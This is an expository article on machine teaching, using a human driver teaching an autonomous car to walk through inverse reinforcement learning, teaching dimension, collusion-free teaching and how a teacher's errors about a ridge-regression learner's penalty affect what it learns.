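# What a teacher must know about the learner's algorithm when the learner sees the world differently

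## Teaching goals by example, and two assumptions about the learner

Machine teaching is the study of how a *teacher* who has a goal can choose examples so that a *learner* acquires the goal from them. The learner may be a person, a robot or a program. The chosen examples or demonstrations make up the *teaching set*, and the *learning algorithm* is the rule that turns a teaching set into one final result, such as a way of classifying pictures or a way of driving.

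A teacher and a learner may describe the world in different terms. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives the example of a human driver who teaches an autonomous car. The driver thinks in high-level concepts, while the car has only distance sensors and cameras. Suppose the driver slows down for a cyclist who looks unsteady. The car registers an object of a certain size four metres ahead, and nothing in its inputs corresponds to "unsteady".

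Drivers cannot give the car a *reward function*, a formula that assigns every situation a number for how good it is, because they do not have such a formula. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a driver trades off on a highway: following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Both could drive, but they doubted that they could say how much weight each factor should get. They add that the true reward may be easy to name in English, such as "personal happiness", but still very hard to express as a function of the car's situation.

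Even if a driver knew her weights, some of them would apply to concepts the car lacks. A heavy penalty for frightening cyclists has no effect if the car has no input for it. Haug and colleagues let the teacher add inputs, but they point out that if she could add any input, she would add the true reward itself and finish in one step. They therefore restrict her to a fixed, finite list of teachable features. For a car, the list is limited by which sensors exist and what they cost, and for a human learner by the need to keep each new concept simple enough to interpret. The same difficulty occurs outside driving. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who knows the correct boundaries between rock types but can convey them to students only by picking rock samples.

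### States, policies and feature expectations

The standard model of a task like driving is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states (the situations the car can be in), a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly by assigning probabilities to several actions. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

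*Features* are the measured properties of a state on which the reward depends, such as the current lane or the distance to the next car. Most of the theory assumes that the reward is linear in them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $w$ lists their weights. The *feature expectations* of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted total of each feature when the car follows that policy:

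$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, and the expected discounted reward of the policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same expected discounted reward, whatever the weights are.

In a two-state example, a car is either at a clear distance from the vehicle in front (the clear state) or near its bumper (the close state). Each state has a feature that equals 1 in that state and 0 in the other. The car starts in the clear state and can stay or switch at each step, with $\gamma = 1/2$. Under the first policy, it switches at every step. Under the second, it moves from clear to close with probability 1/2 at each step, and once close, it stays there.

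| Step | Discount | Chance of being clear, alternating | Discounted | Chance of being clear, coin | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| All steps | 2 | | 4/3 | | 4/3 |

The discounts add up to 2, so both policies leave 2/3 for the close state and have feature expectations (4/3, 2/3). With a weight of +1 on clear and −1 on close, each earns 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3. With weights of −5 and +2, each earns −16/3. But the two rides would feel different to a passenger, because the first car surges back and forth forever and the second ends up tailgating. If passengers dislike surging and no feature records it, the two policies have equal reward in the model even though their true rewards differ.

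### Inverse reinforcement learning and feature matching

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is good under that function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that it has too many solutions. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

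Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by not trying to recover the true reward. Their learner looks for a policy whose feature expectations equal those of the demonstrations, an approach called *feature matching*. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It computes the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops once no choice of weights leaves a margin above a small number $\varepsilon$. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the mixture's reward differs from the demonstrator's by at most $\varepsilon$. A real teacher shows a finite number of trips, which adds another error. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek,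 Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) bounds the total loss by $2\varepsilon$ when the demonstrations come from an optimal policy and their averages are accurate to within $\varepsilon$.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated highway with fifteen features. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policy resembled the demonstrated style every time. Some details matched less closely than others. In the nasty style, the collision figure was 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy, but the share of time in the middle lane was 0.467 for the demonstrator and only 0.320 for the learned policy. They also chose each policy by inspection after thirty rounds, so the results depended partly on human judgment.

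The guarantee requires the learner to have the features on which the reward depends, a condition that the driver and her car do not meet. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features capture the reward only approximately, the extra loss grows in proportion to the largest error. This bound is reassuring when the errors are small, but it guarantees little when the learner lacks a heavily weighted feature.

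Feature matching also doesn't determine which policy the learner adopts, because many policies can have the same feature expectations, as the two-state example showed. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the earlier method for offering no way to choose among them. Their rule is to choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the features and is otherwise as close to uniform as possible. A learner that has all the relevant features gets the same reward whichever matching policy it chooses.

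This changes when a feature is missing. Suppose the car in the two-state example has a single input, "on the road", which equals 1 in both states. Every policy has a feature expectation of 2. The driver, whose true weights are +1 for clear and −1 for close, demonstrates staying clear permanently, which is worth 2. A maximum-entropy learner rates all paths equally good and switches between the states at random, for an expected reward of 1. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a margin of zero, so it stops in the first round and returns whatever policy it started with. That policy might move close at the first opportunity and stay there, which is worth 1 − (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.

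### Two assumptions about the learner

What the driver can promise about her car thus depends on what she knows about it. The *consistent set* contains every rule, reward function or policy that fits the teaching set as the learner sees it. The learner might end up with any of them. In the last example, the consistent set contains every policy.

Under the first assumption the teacher knows the learning algorithm, call it $A$, and can compute the result $A(D)$ of any teaching set $D$. She picks the set that maximises

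$$R(A(D)) - \text{cost}(D).$$

Zhu and colleagues treat this as two problems, one inside the other. The learner solves the inner problem by fitting its model to the data, and the teacher solves the outer one by choosing the data. She cannot even write down the outer problem without knowing the learner's algorithm. Knowing it lets her make precise predictions. For example, a driver who knows that her one-input car follows the maximum-entropy rule can predict a reward of exactly 1. However, even simple versions of the teaching problem are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

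Under the second assumption the teacher knows only the consistent set $C(D)$ and must be content with its worst member. She maximises

$$\min_{\pi \in C(D)} R(\pi) - \text{cost}(D),$$

and for the one-input car the minimum is 0. No demonstration raises it, because all demonstrations look alike to that car, and only a new sensor would help. Haug and colleagues work in this spirit. They assume that the learner can match the feature expectations it perceives and leave the algorithm unspecified, and their bound on the loss depends on the *teaching risk*, a measure of how much of the true reward lies in directions the learner cannot perceive. They also warn against a tempting shortcut, which is to simulate the learner with some other algorithm that matches features. The real learner may do far worse than the simulated one, although the two look the same in the learner's own features.

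The learner's result belongs to the consistent set, so its reward can't fall below that of the worst member. The second assumption therefore gives a lower guaranteed reward, which holds for every algorithm that fits the teaching set. Some algorithms don't. For example, a regression learner that shrinks its estimates toward zero does not exactly fit the examples it learned from, and can end up outside the consistent set. The teacher must also be right about what the learner perceives and which rules it considers, or she will compute the wrong set.

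The two assumptions are more similar than they seem. Zhu and colleagues consider a teacher who must use one teaching set for a class of students with different known algorithms, and who plans for the worst student. If the class includes a student for every algorithm that fits the examples, her problem is the same as under the second assumption.

### Grades of knowledge

Zhu and colleagues sort learners by how much the teacher knows about them. At one end, the teacher has full knowledge. If the learner improves its model in small steps, for example, the teacher knows where it starts, what error it reduces and how large the steps are. Zhu and colleagues also include here a learner that keeps the whole list of consistent rules, because the teacher knows both the list and the procedure. Such a learner differs from one that settles on a single consistent rule by a method the teacher cannot see.

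A teacher's knowledge of the learner can be partial in different ways. She may know the form of the algorithm but not one of its settings, in which case she can ask the learner for a prediction and use the answer to revise her estimate of the setting. Under the second assumption, she knows what the learner perceives but not how it chooses. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), teacher and learner use different features, and the teacher sets exams to estimate the learner's progress. In *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025), the teacher is uncertain about what students perceive, so it keeps a running estimate of which features each group can observe and chooses what to teach accordingly. *Teaching the Harness* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. A teacher watches a student model work in its usual software,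 infers its limits, tests that diagnosis with probes, and keeps only the written instructions that help the student on comparable tasks.

The *black-box learner* is at the far end. The teacher can observe its answers or behaviour but not its algorithm. She can try a teaching set, see how well the learner does, and try another.

To compare teachers across these grades, one has to ask what the teacher knew, what her method required in examples, computation, questions to the learner or new sensors, and what happened when her knowledge was wrong. The kind of error in her knowledge can matter more than its size. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that gives each candidate rule a score, multiplies the score by $1-\eta$ whenever an example contradicts the rule, and then draws a rule at random in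 proportion to the scores. Here $\eta$ acts as a learning rate. If the teacher misjudges the starting scores by up to 50 per cent in either direction, the learner's error is at most three times her target. But if she misjudges $\eta$ by any fixed amount, however small, there are tasks on which the learner ends with an error of one half or more, no better than guessing at random.

They found that the teacher's main problem is misjudging when to stop. In simulations with 160 pictures of moths and butterflies, a teacher who overestimated the learning rate stopped too early and left the learner with a high error, while one who underestimated it kept showing examples long after they had stopped being useful. Measuring the learner's real progress during teaching would mostly fix this.

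Devidze and colleagues also tested errors in the teacher's knowledge of the learner's features, and teaching still worked reasonably well. But the errors were small shifts in each picture's position, assumed to change few of the learner's answers. That result doesn't cover a car with no input at all for an unsteady cyclist.

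## A learner who keeps every rule that fits the examples

A teacher who knows only the consistent set can still be sure of the result if she narrows that set down to one rule. The classical theory of teaching is about how many examples this takes. Its learner, usually called a *version-space learner*, starts with a list of candidate rules, each of which labels every instance positive or negative. The learner crosses out every rule that an example contradicts and keeps the rest.

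Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* of such a list. For each rule $h$ on the list $\mathcal{H}$, they look for the smallest teaching set $D$ that leaves only $h$ in the consistent set $C(D)$. The teaching dimension is the size of this set for the rule that needs the most examples:

$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathcal{H}) = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \min\{|D| : C(D) = \{h\}\}.$$

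Shinohara and Miyano independently arrived at the same measure. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher needs the smallest set of examples that together eliminate them all. Goldman and Kearns show that finding this set is equivalent to minimum set cover, an NP-hard problem.

A teaching set of this kind works on every learner that fits its examples. This excludes the regression learner that shrinks its estimates. The teacher must also know the list of candidate rules. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues point out in *Teaching a black-box learner* that real teachers often do not know this list and may then have to question the learner as they teach.

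### Two examples for a threshold

Suppose a car should brake whenever it approaches an obstacle at or above a certain speed, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The driver's threshold is 0.3. If all speeds are equally likely, a car that learns the threshold $\hat\theta$ makes the wrong decision with probability $|\hat\theta - 0.3|$. Zhu and colleagues use a threshold like this to compare three sources of examples.

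| Who picks the examples | Uncertainty after $n$ examples | Needed for error 0.001 | Needed for error 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | about $1/n$ | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| The learner | $1/2^n$ | about 10 | about 20 |
| The teacher | as small as she likes once $n = 2$ | 2 | 2 |

The speeds in $n$ random examples lie about $1/n$ apart, and the threshold could be anywhere in the gap around 0.3. A car that chooses which speeds to have labeled can halve the range of possible thresholds each time. It tries 0.5 (brake), then 0.25 (don't), then 0.375 (brake), and after ten labels the remaining range is 1/1,024 wide. The driver already knows the threshold is 0.3, so she shows 0.2995 with the label "don't brake" and 0.3005 with the label "brake". Every threshold that fits these examples lies between the two speeds, so the car's error is at most 0.0005 whichever one it adopts.

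The teacher cannot teach the threshold 0.3 exactly this way, because the two examples always leave a gap and every threshold in the gap fits. Liu and Zhu note in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) that no finite set of examples singles out one real-valued target for a version-space learner. If the possible thresholds lie on a finite grid, two neighbouring points are enough, and *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) gives a teaching dimension of 2 for that case.

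The two examples must also give different readings on the car's speed sensor. Suppose the sensor rounds to the nearest hundredth. Both speeds then register as 0.30, one labelled "brake" and the other "don't", so no threshold fits and the car is left with no rule. The driver can show 0.29 and 0.31 instead, but the car can only switch its behaviour where the reading changes, at 0.295 or 0.305, so its error will be 0.005 whatever she shows. A teacher who overlooked the rounding would have promised an error a tenth that size.

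### What a known ranking saves

Now suppose the car has to learn which road users need extra room when it passes them. There are three kinds of road user and four candidate rules. The last two columns give the smallest teaching set for each of two learners. The driver knows only that the first learner will choose a rule that fits its examples. For the second, she also knows that it will choose "nobody" whenever that rule fits.

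| Extra room for | Cyclist | Horse | Lorry | Any learner that fits its examples | Learner that ranks "nobody" highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | − | − | − | cyclist −, horse −, lorry − | no examples |
| cyclists only | + | − | − | cyclist + | cyclist + |
| horses only | − | + | − | horse + | horse + |
| lorries only | − | − | + | lorry + | lorry + |

The teaching dimension of the list is 3, because the driver needs three examples to teach "nobody". If she leaves out the lorry, "lorries only" still fits. With a thousand kinds of road user, she would need a thousand examples for "nobody" and one for each of the other rules. Goldman and Kearns analyse a mirror image of this list and prove that the teaching dimension can never exceed the number of rules minus one. They also prove that whenever it reaches that value, deleting one rule reduces it to 1.

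*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) studies learners that rank the rules and adopt the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. A teacher who knows the ranking only has to eliminate the rules ranked above her target. If "nobody" ranks highest, the driver can teach it without showing any examples, and no rule on the list needs more than one.

Knowing the learner's ranking doesn't always help. If the car ranked "nobody" last, the driver would still need all three examples. The *preference-based teaching dimension* is the number of examples needed under the best possible ranking, so it applies to a teacher who can choose the learner's ranking. A driver whose car came with a different ranking may need as many examples as she would without knowing it.

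*Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) introduces recursive teaching, which derives a ranking from the list of rules itself. Teacher and learner each set aside the rules that are easiest to teach, then the easiest among those that remain, and so on. A rule's examples only have to distinguish it from the rules still on the list when its turn comes. Here the three single-user rules go first, because each needs only one example. "Nobody" is then the only rule left and needs no example. Teacher and learner can each work out the ranking from the list, so they don't have to agree on one beforehand, but each must rely on the other to follow the procedure. For finite lists, Gao and colleagues show that recursive teaching needs exactly as many examples as the best possible ranking.

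When the list of rules is infinite, a learner's ranking of them can reduce the number of examples needed from infinitely many to one. For example, the list might contain all rules of the form "every speed from 0 up to and including $a$ is safe", with $a$ below 1. If the learner prefers shorter intervals, the teacher can convey $a$ exactly by showing $a$ itself as a safe speed, because every shorter interval excludes $a$ and every longer one ranks lower. A learner without a ranking would need infinitely many unsafe examples approaching $a$ from above. Recursive teaching also fails here, because no rule on the list is easy enough to set aside first. For rules that divide a space with a flat boundary, Gao and colleagues prove that six examples suffice in any number of dimensions if the ranking is right, while recursive teaching again needs infinitely many.

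If the teacher is wrong about the learner's ranking, the error can be large. Suppose $a$ is 0.3 and the learner prefers long intervals. It sees that 0.3 is safe and concludes that almost any speed up to 1 is safe too. If the teacher had also shown that 0.301 is unsafe, any learner that fits its examples would have been within 0.001 of $a$. By relying on the ranking, she saved one example and could teach $a$ exactly if she was right, but she risked an error of nearly 0.7. In the table, only one row carries this risk. If the driver shows no examples to a car that, unknown to the driver, favours "lorries only", the car learns that rule. Showing "cyclist +" works under any ranking because only one rule fits it.

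### Codes, and rules against them

If a learner adopts rules that its examples do not force on it, teacher and learner could be using a code. Suppose the driver and her car have agreed that a picture of a cyclist means "horses only", a horse means "lorries only", a lorry means "cyclists only" and no picture means "nobody". The driver can then convey any of these rules with at most one picture, whatever the picture's label. But the car is looking up the rule in a table, and the picture teaches it nothing about who needs room. The literature calls this *collusion* or a coding trick.

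Zilles and colleagues doubt that a human teacher could always set up such a code, since she may not represent the rules the way the machine does. In theory, though, collusion would make every teaching dimension trivially small, so a definition has to exclude it. Goldman and Kearns excluded it by requiring the teacher to succeed with every learner whose rule fits the examples. That requirement can take many examples to meet, such as the thousand for "nobody".

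Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, wanted to let the teacher adapt to one particular learner without letting the two collude. They required the learner to still reach the target if someone adds more true examples to the teaching set. The picture code fails this test. To teach "nobody", the driver shows no picture. If a bystander then adds a picture of a cyclist, correctly labelled as needing no extra room, the car decodes it as "horses only". The learner that ranks "nobody" highest passes, because "nobody" also fits the bystander's example.

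How few examples can a teacher get away with under this rule? Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles answered the question in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019). Their *no-clash* condition forbids the teacher to use two teaching sets that each fit the other's target, and they prove that no method obeying Goldman and Mathias's rule needs fewer examples. Four rules about cyclists and horses show how much this allows:

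| Extra room for | Cyclist | Horse | Teaching set |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | − | − | cyclist − |
| horses only | − | + | horse + |
| both | + | + | cyclist + |
| cyclists only | + | − | horse − |

Without further knowledge of the learner, each rule needs two examples. The one-example sets in the table never clash, so they are legitimate under the rule, but they require a learner with circular preferences. It picks "neither" over "horses only" after "cyclist −", "horses only" over "both" after "horse +", "both" over "cyclists only" after "cyclist +", and "cyclists only" over "neither" after "horse −". No ranking can produce these choices. The driver could rely on such a car only if she knew its table of responses, which is close to having agreed on a code.

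Gao and colleagues' version of the requirement covers any examples the learner might see. Once the learner has settled on a rule, further examples that fit that rule must not make it switch to another. The circular learner violates this version if it makes a guess before seeing any examples. Suppose it guesses "neither". The example "horse −" fits that guess but moves the learner to "cyclists only". *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, by Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, calls Goldman and Mathias's condition "weak" and also studies a more restrictive one. Both papers acknowledge that no definition of collusion is generally accepted.

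Zilles and colleagues propose a different test. Reordering the instances, reordering the rules or swapping the labels on an instance should not change the number or choice of examples. A code that depends on numbering fails this test too. One of their own methods passes it but breaks Goldman and Mathias's rule. The method starts from the ordinary smallest teaching sets and keeps only a part of each that occurs in no other rule's set. With slow, medium and fast speeds, the teacher can convey "brake at medium and fast" by showing "slow: don't brake", and "brake only at fast" by showing "fast: brake". If a bystander adds the other example, the learner cannot tell which one the teacher sent.

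The more permissive test can greatly reduce the number of examples a teacher needs. To teach a rule that combines $m$ yes-or-no conditions with "and", Zilles and colleagues need two examples, while the ordinary teaching dimension is $2^m$, or 1,024 for ten conditions. Goldman and Kearns describe a result by Jackson and Tomkins for a much stricter model. The teacher may collude with the learner, but a hostile teacher must not be able to trick the learner into adopting a rule that contradicts the examples. In this model the teacher has to eliminate every wrong rule, even if she knows the learner.

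Theorists also want to know whether teaching is ever harder than learning from random examples. They usually compare teaching with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of instances that the rules on a list can label in every possible combination, which roughly determines how many random examples a learner needs. The ordinary teaching dimension has no fixed relation to it. For example, the list with "nobody" has a VC dimension of 1 however many road users it covers. For no-clash teaching, a preprint from March 2026 gives an answer in its title, *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*. However, *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, from October 2026, still refers to the connection that such a result would establish, so the question may not be settled yet.

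### Learners who misjudge what fits

All these results assume that the learner can tell whether a rule fits an example. People and language models sometimes get this wrong. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) write $\gamma(h, x)$ for the probability that a learner misjudges how rule $h$ labels instance $x$. In one of their examples, a teacher wants to teach "numbers ending in 7" and rule out "prime numbers". She could show 27 as a positive example, but a learner that mistakes 27 for a prime one time in ten will sometimes keep the wrong rule. Showing 13 as a negative example would be better, because the learner rarely misjudges it.

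If a version-space learner wrongly decides that an example contradicts the target, it rules the target out for good. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the target remains after ten examples with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and a longer lesson makes losing it more likely. Telle and colleagues therefore also consider a "prudent" learner, which counts how many examples each rule seems to fit and adopts a rule with the highest count.

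They work through a case with two rules and two instances, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The target labels $x_1$ negative and $x_2$ positive, and its rival does the opposite. The learner misjudges $x_1$ 10 per cent of the time and $x_2$ 20 per cent of the time. If the teacher shows only $x_2$, the learner has to check both rules correctly, which happens with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. With $x_1$ alone the figure is 0.81, and with both it is 0.8928. Telle and colleagues go on to state that extra examples can never hurt the prudent learner if its error rates are below one half and the same for every rule. This seems too strong. If the error rate on $x_2$ were 40 per cent, showing both examples would succeed with probability 0.745, less than the 0.81 for $x_1$ alone, because a wrong verdict on $x_2$ can bring the rival level with the target. (This counts ties as failures, as they do.)

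With such a learner the teacher can no longer guarantee the target, so they relax the goal. In *probably approximately correct teaching*, she chooses a small set $D$ such that

$$P\big[\mathrm{sim}(L(D), h^*) \ge q\big] \ge p.$$

Here $L(D)$ is the rule the learner adopts, $h^*$ is the target, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the share of instances on which the two agree. The teacher sets $q$, how close the rule must be to the target, and $p$, how likely the rule must be to come that close.

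That definition suits a learner that only has to name the rule for somebody else to apply. A car has to apply the rule itself, and it will keep making the same mistakes. For this situation, Telle and colleagues compare the target with the learner's own fallible use of the rule. In the two-rule case, a learner with the right rule applies it correctly only 85 per cent of the time, so no teaching set can achieve $q = 0.9$.

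They tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, with its reasoning effort set to minimal. Each of the five rules picked out the multiples of one divisor (5, 7, 11, 13 or 17) among the numbers from 1 to 1,000. For every number and every divisor, they first asked the model 20 times whether the number was divisible by the divisor. The checking error was the share of wrong answers. They then used numbers divisible by exactly one of the five divisors as single-example teaching sets, and asked the model 100 times for each set which of the five rules it was.

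When the teacher used numbers with a low checking error, the model gave the wrong rule less than 10 per cent of the time, and often never. A teacher who ignored checking errors could pick a number for which the model gave the wrong rule over 50 per cent of the time, and in some cases every time. But some numbers with a high checking error also worked perfectly well. One simple method of choosing numbers from the measured errors gave 10, 14, 11, 13 and 34 for the five rules, and the model's error on them was at most 2 per cent.

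The results were much weaker when the model had to combine a positive and a negative example. Checking errors still correlated with teaching errors, but less closely, and the sets chosen by the same kind of method failed between 39 and 100 per cent of the time. The single-example result is also less surprising than it sounds, because asking which of five numbers divides 34 is nearly the same task as asking whether each of them does, so errors on one were bound to appear in the other.

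The teacher in this experiment did not know the model's learning algorithm and used a table of error rates instead. Compiling the table took 100,000 questions for five rules. Telle and colleagues chose a weak model because stronger ones make almost no mistakes on these divisibility checks, which would have left too little to measure.

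## A regression learner whose algorithm the teacher knows or misjudges

Most machine-learning programs adjust some numbers to make a measure of error as small as possible and settle on one answer, rather than crossing rules off a list. Suppose a driver wants to teach her car to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front at every speed. If $x$ is the speed in units of 10 metres per second and $y$ is the gap in units of 20 metres, her rule is $y = \theta x$ with $\theta = 1$. She can't type the number in, so she shows the car speeds paired with gaps, and the car computes an estimate $\hat\theta$.

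The car uses *ridge regression*. It looks for a number that fits the examples but also pays a penalty for large values, which keeps it from chasing noise in the data. The driver's problem contains the car's problem:

$$\min_{D}\; (\hat\theta-\theta)^2 + c\,|D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{t}\; \tfrac12\!\!\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\!(tx-y)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}t^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and each example in the teaching set $D$ costs the driver $c$. Zhu and colleagues also describe two variants. In the first, the teacher fixes the largest error she will accept and uses as few examples as possible. In the second, she fixes the number of examples and makes the error as small as possible. The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed in the first variant when no error is allowed.

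The inner problem has a simple solution. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+\lambda}, \qquad \text{or} \quad \hat\theta=\frac{xy}{x^2+\lambda} \;\text{ for a single example.}$$

### A true example that teaches the wrong number

The driver shows one true example, (1, 1), which means keeping a 20-metre gap at 10 metres per second. A car without a penalty ($\lambda = 0$) uses ordinary least squares and learns $\theta = 1$. A car with $\lambda = 1$ learns $\theta = 0.5$ and will follow one second behind instead of two. Only one value of $\theta$ fits the example, so a teacher who relied on the consistent set would have guaranteed zero error. She would have been assuming that the learner's algorithm fits the data exactly, which is easy to overlook as an assumption and is false for the car with $\lambda = 1$.

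A driver who knows $\lambda$ can compensate. She solves the formula for $y$ and shows

$$y = \theta x + \frac{\lambda\theta}{x},$$

which is 2 for a speed of 1. The car sees a gap of 40 metres, shrinks its estimate by half and ends up at exactly 1. But 40 metres is not the gap she wants at that speed, so she has taught the right rule with a false label. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who may do this a lying teacher, as opposed to an honest one who must label everything correctly, and they note that lying may raise ethical questions in education. An attacker who poisons a spam filter's training data solves the same kind of problem with a worse target.

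The driver can exaggerate each label only slightly if she uses many examples. The estimate is exact whenever the excess in the labels, weighted by speed, adds up to $\lambda\theta$. With a hundred examples at speed 1, she can label each one 1.01. She can also mix one exaggerated example with any number of true ones, because a true example adds nothing to the excess. For instance, (1, 2) and (1, 1) together give $3/(2+1) = 1$. The lesson therefore still works if a bystander adds true examples, as Goldman and Mathias required of collusion-free teaching, even though one of the driver's examples is false.

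Because real measurements are noisy, some recorded gaps will be a little too long by chance, and a teacher can choose more of those instead of giving false labels. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (2018) tests this with a ridge learner whose penalty of 0.1 the teacher knows. The teacher receives random examples with noisy labels and searches for the subset that brings the learner closest to the target. The learner's error was far smaller with the chosen subset than with the full sample. Every label in the subset is a real measurement, but the selection is biased, and the teacher must know the penalty to bias it correctly.

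An honest driver, who doesn't select or exaggerate examples, can still get her car close to $\theta$. The car learns $\theta\,s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s = \sum x^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, she needs 99 copies of (1, 1) to reach 0.99, and no finite number reaches 1. But she only needs to know an upper limit on $\lambda$ to decide how many examples are enough.

### What the algorithm saves when there are more weights

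The advantage of knowing the algorithm grows with the number of weights. Suppose the right gap depends equally on speed and on how wet the road is, so the target weights are (1, 1). A learner that only fits its examples needs two of them, because one example leaves a line of possible weights. With a thousand weights, it would need a thousand examples. Liu and Zhu prove in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* that a ridge learner with a known penalty needs only one example, however many weights there are. The teacher uses the target weights as the inputs and adds $\lambda$ to the true label. For $\lambda = 1$, she shows speed 1, wetness 1 and a gap of 3, and the learner arrives at (1, 1). A learner that fits this example exactly might end up with (3, 0) or (0, 3), but never with (1, 1), because those weights give the true gap of 2.

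If the rule also includes a constant offset that the learner doesn't penalise, two examples are enough. The teacher puts one label above the true line and the other equally far below it to exaggerate the slope, which the learner will then flatten.

Liu and Zhu find that other algorithms require different numbers of examples. A *support vector machine* and *logistic regression* are two common methods for sorting things into two classes with a weighted sum. To teach the exact weights (1, 1) with $\lambda = 1$ and no offset, the teacher needs two examples for a support vector machine and eight for logistic regression. A stronger penalty increases both numbers, because each example can offset only a limited amount of it. However, the teacher often needs to teach only the boundary between the classes, which stays the same if both weights are doubled. A single example is enough to teach the boundary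 to either learner.

If the ridge learner's true penalty is 2 instead of 1, the lesson above gives it the weights (0.75, 0.75), which are both too small by the same factor. This error is dangerous if a car uses the weights directly to set its gap. But if they were the weights of a reward function, the car would still rank every policy in the right order.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the driver believes that the penalty is $\lambda_g$ when it is really $\lambda_t$. Putting her label into the car's formula gives

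$$\hat\theta = \theta\,\frac{x^2+\lambda_g}{x^2+\lambda_t}.$$

If the driver guesses that the penalty is 1 when it is 2, the car learns 2/3 from an example at $x = 1$. From an example at $x = 10$ it learns 101/102, or about 0.99, because the penalty is small compared with $x^2 = 100$. A large input makes the driver's wrong guess almost harmless, but here $x = 10$ would mean driving at 360 kilometres per hour. At $x = 3$, a fast motorway speed, the car learns 10/11, or about 0.91.

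A guess that is too low can't do worse than an honest example, which is equivalent to guessing zero, but the error from a guess that is too high has no limit. If the driver assumes a penalty of 100 and the true value is 1, the example at $x = 1$ teaches the car 50.5. Correcting the label gives a smaller error than an honest example only when the guess is less than twice the true penalty.

If the teacher knows only that the learner's penalty is one of two values, no finite teaching set is guaranteed to teach a nonzero target $\theta$ exactly. For any such set, let $p = \sum xy$ and $s = \sum x^2$. A learner with penalty $\lambda$ gets the target right only if $p = \theta(s+\lambda)$. If the same set also worked for a learner with penalty $\lambda'$, then $\theta(s+\lambda) = \theta(s+\lambda')$, so the penalties would have to be equal unless $\theta$ is zero.

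### Designing for a range of penalties

If the driver knows only that the penalty lies between 1 and 2, she can choose the label that minimizes the largest possible error. The car's estimate falls as the penalty rises, so the largest error occurs at one end of the range. She therefore picks the label that makes the errors at the two ends equal. At $x = 1$ this means $y/2 - 1 = 1 - y/3$, which gives $y = 2.4$.

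| Label at $x = 1$ | Assumption behind it | Learned if $\lambda = 1$ | Learned if $\lambda = 2$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the car fits its examples | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | $\lambda$ is 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.4 | $\lambda$ is between 1 and 2 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | $\lambda$ is 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, solve this problem for a class of ridge learners that share one lesson but have different known penalties. The calculation is the same as for one car with a range of possible penalties. For penalties from $\lambda_L$ to $\lambda_U$, the smallest achievable worst-case error is

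$$\frac{\lambda_U-\lambda_L}{\lambda_L+\lambda_U+2s}\,|\theta|.$$

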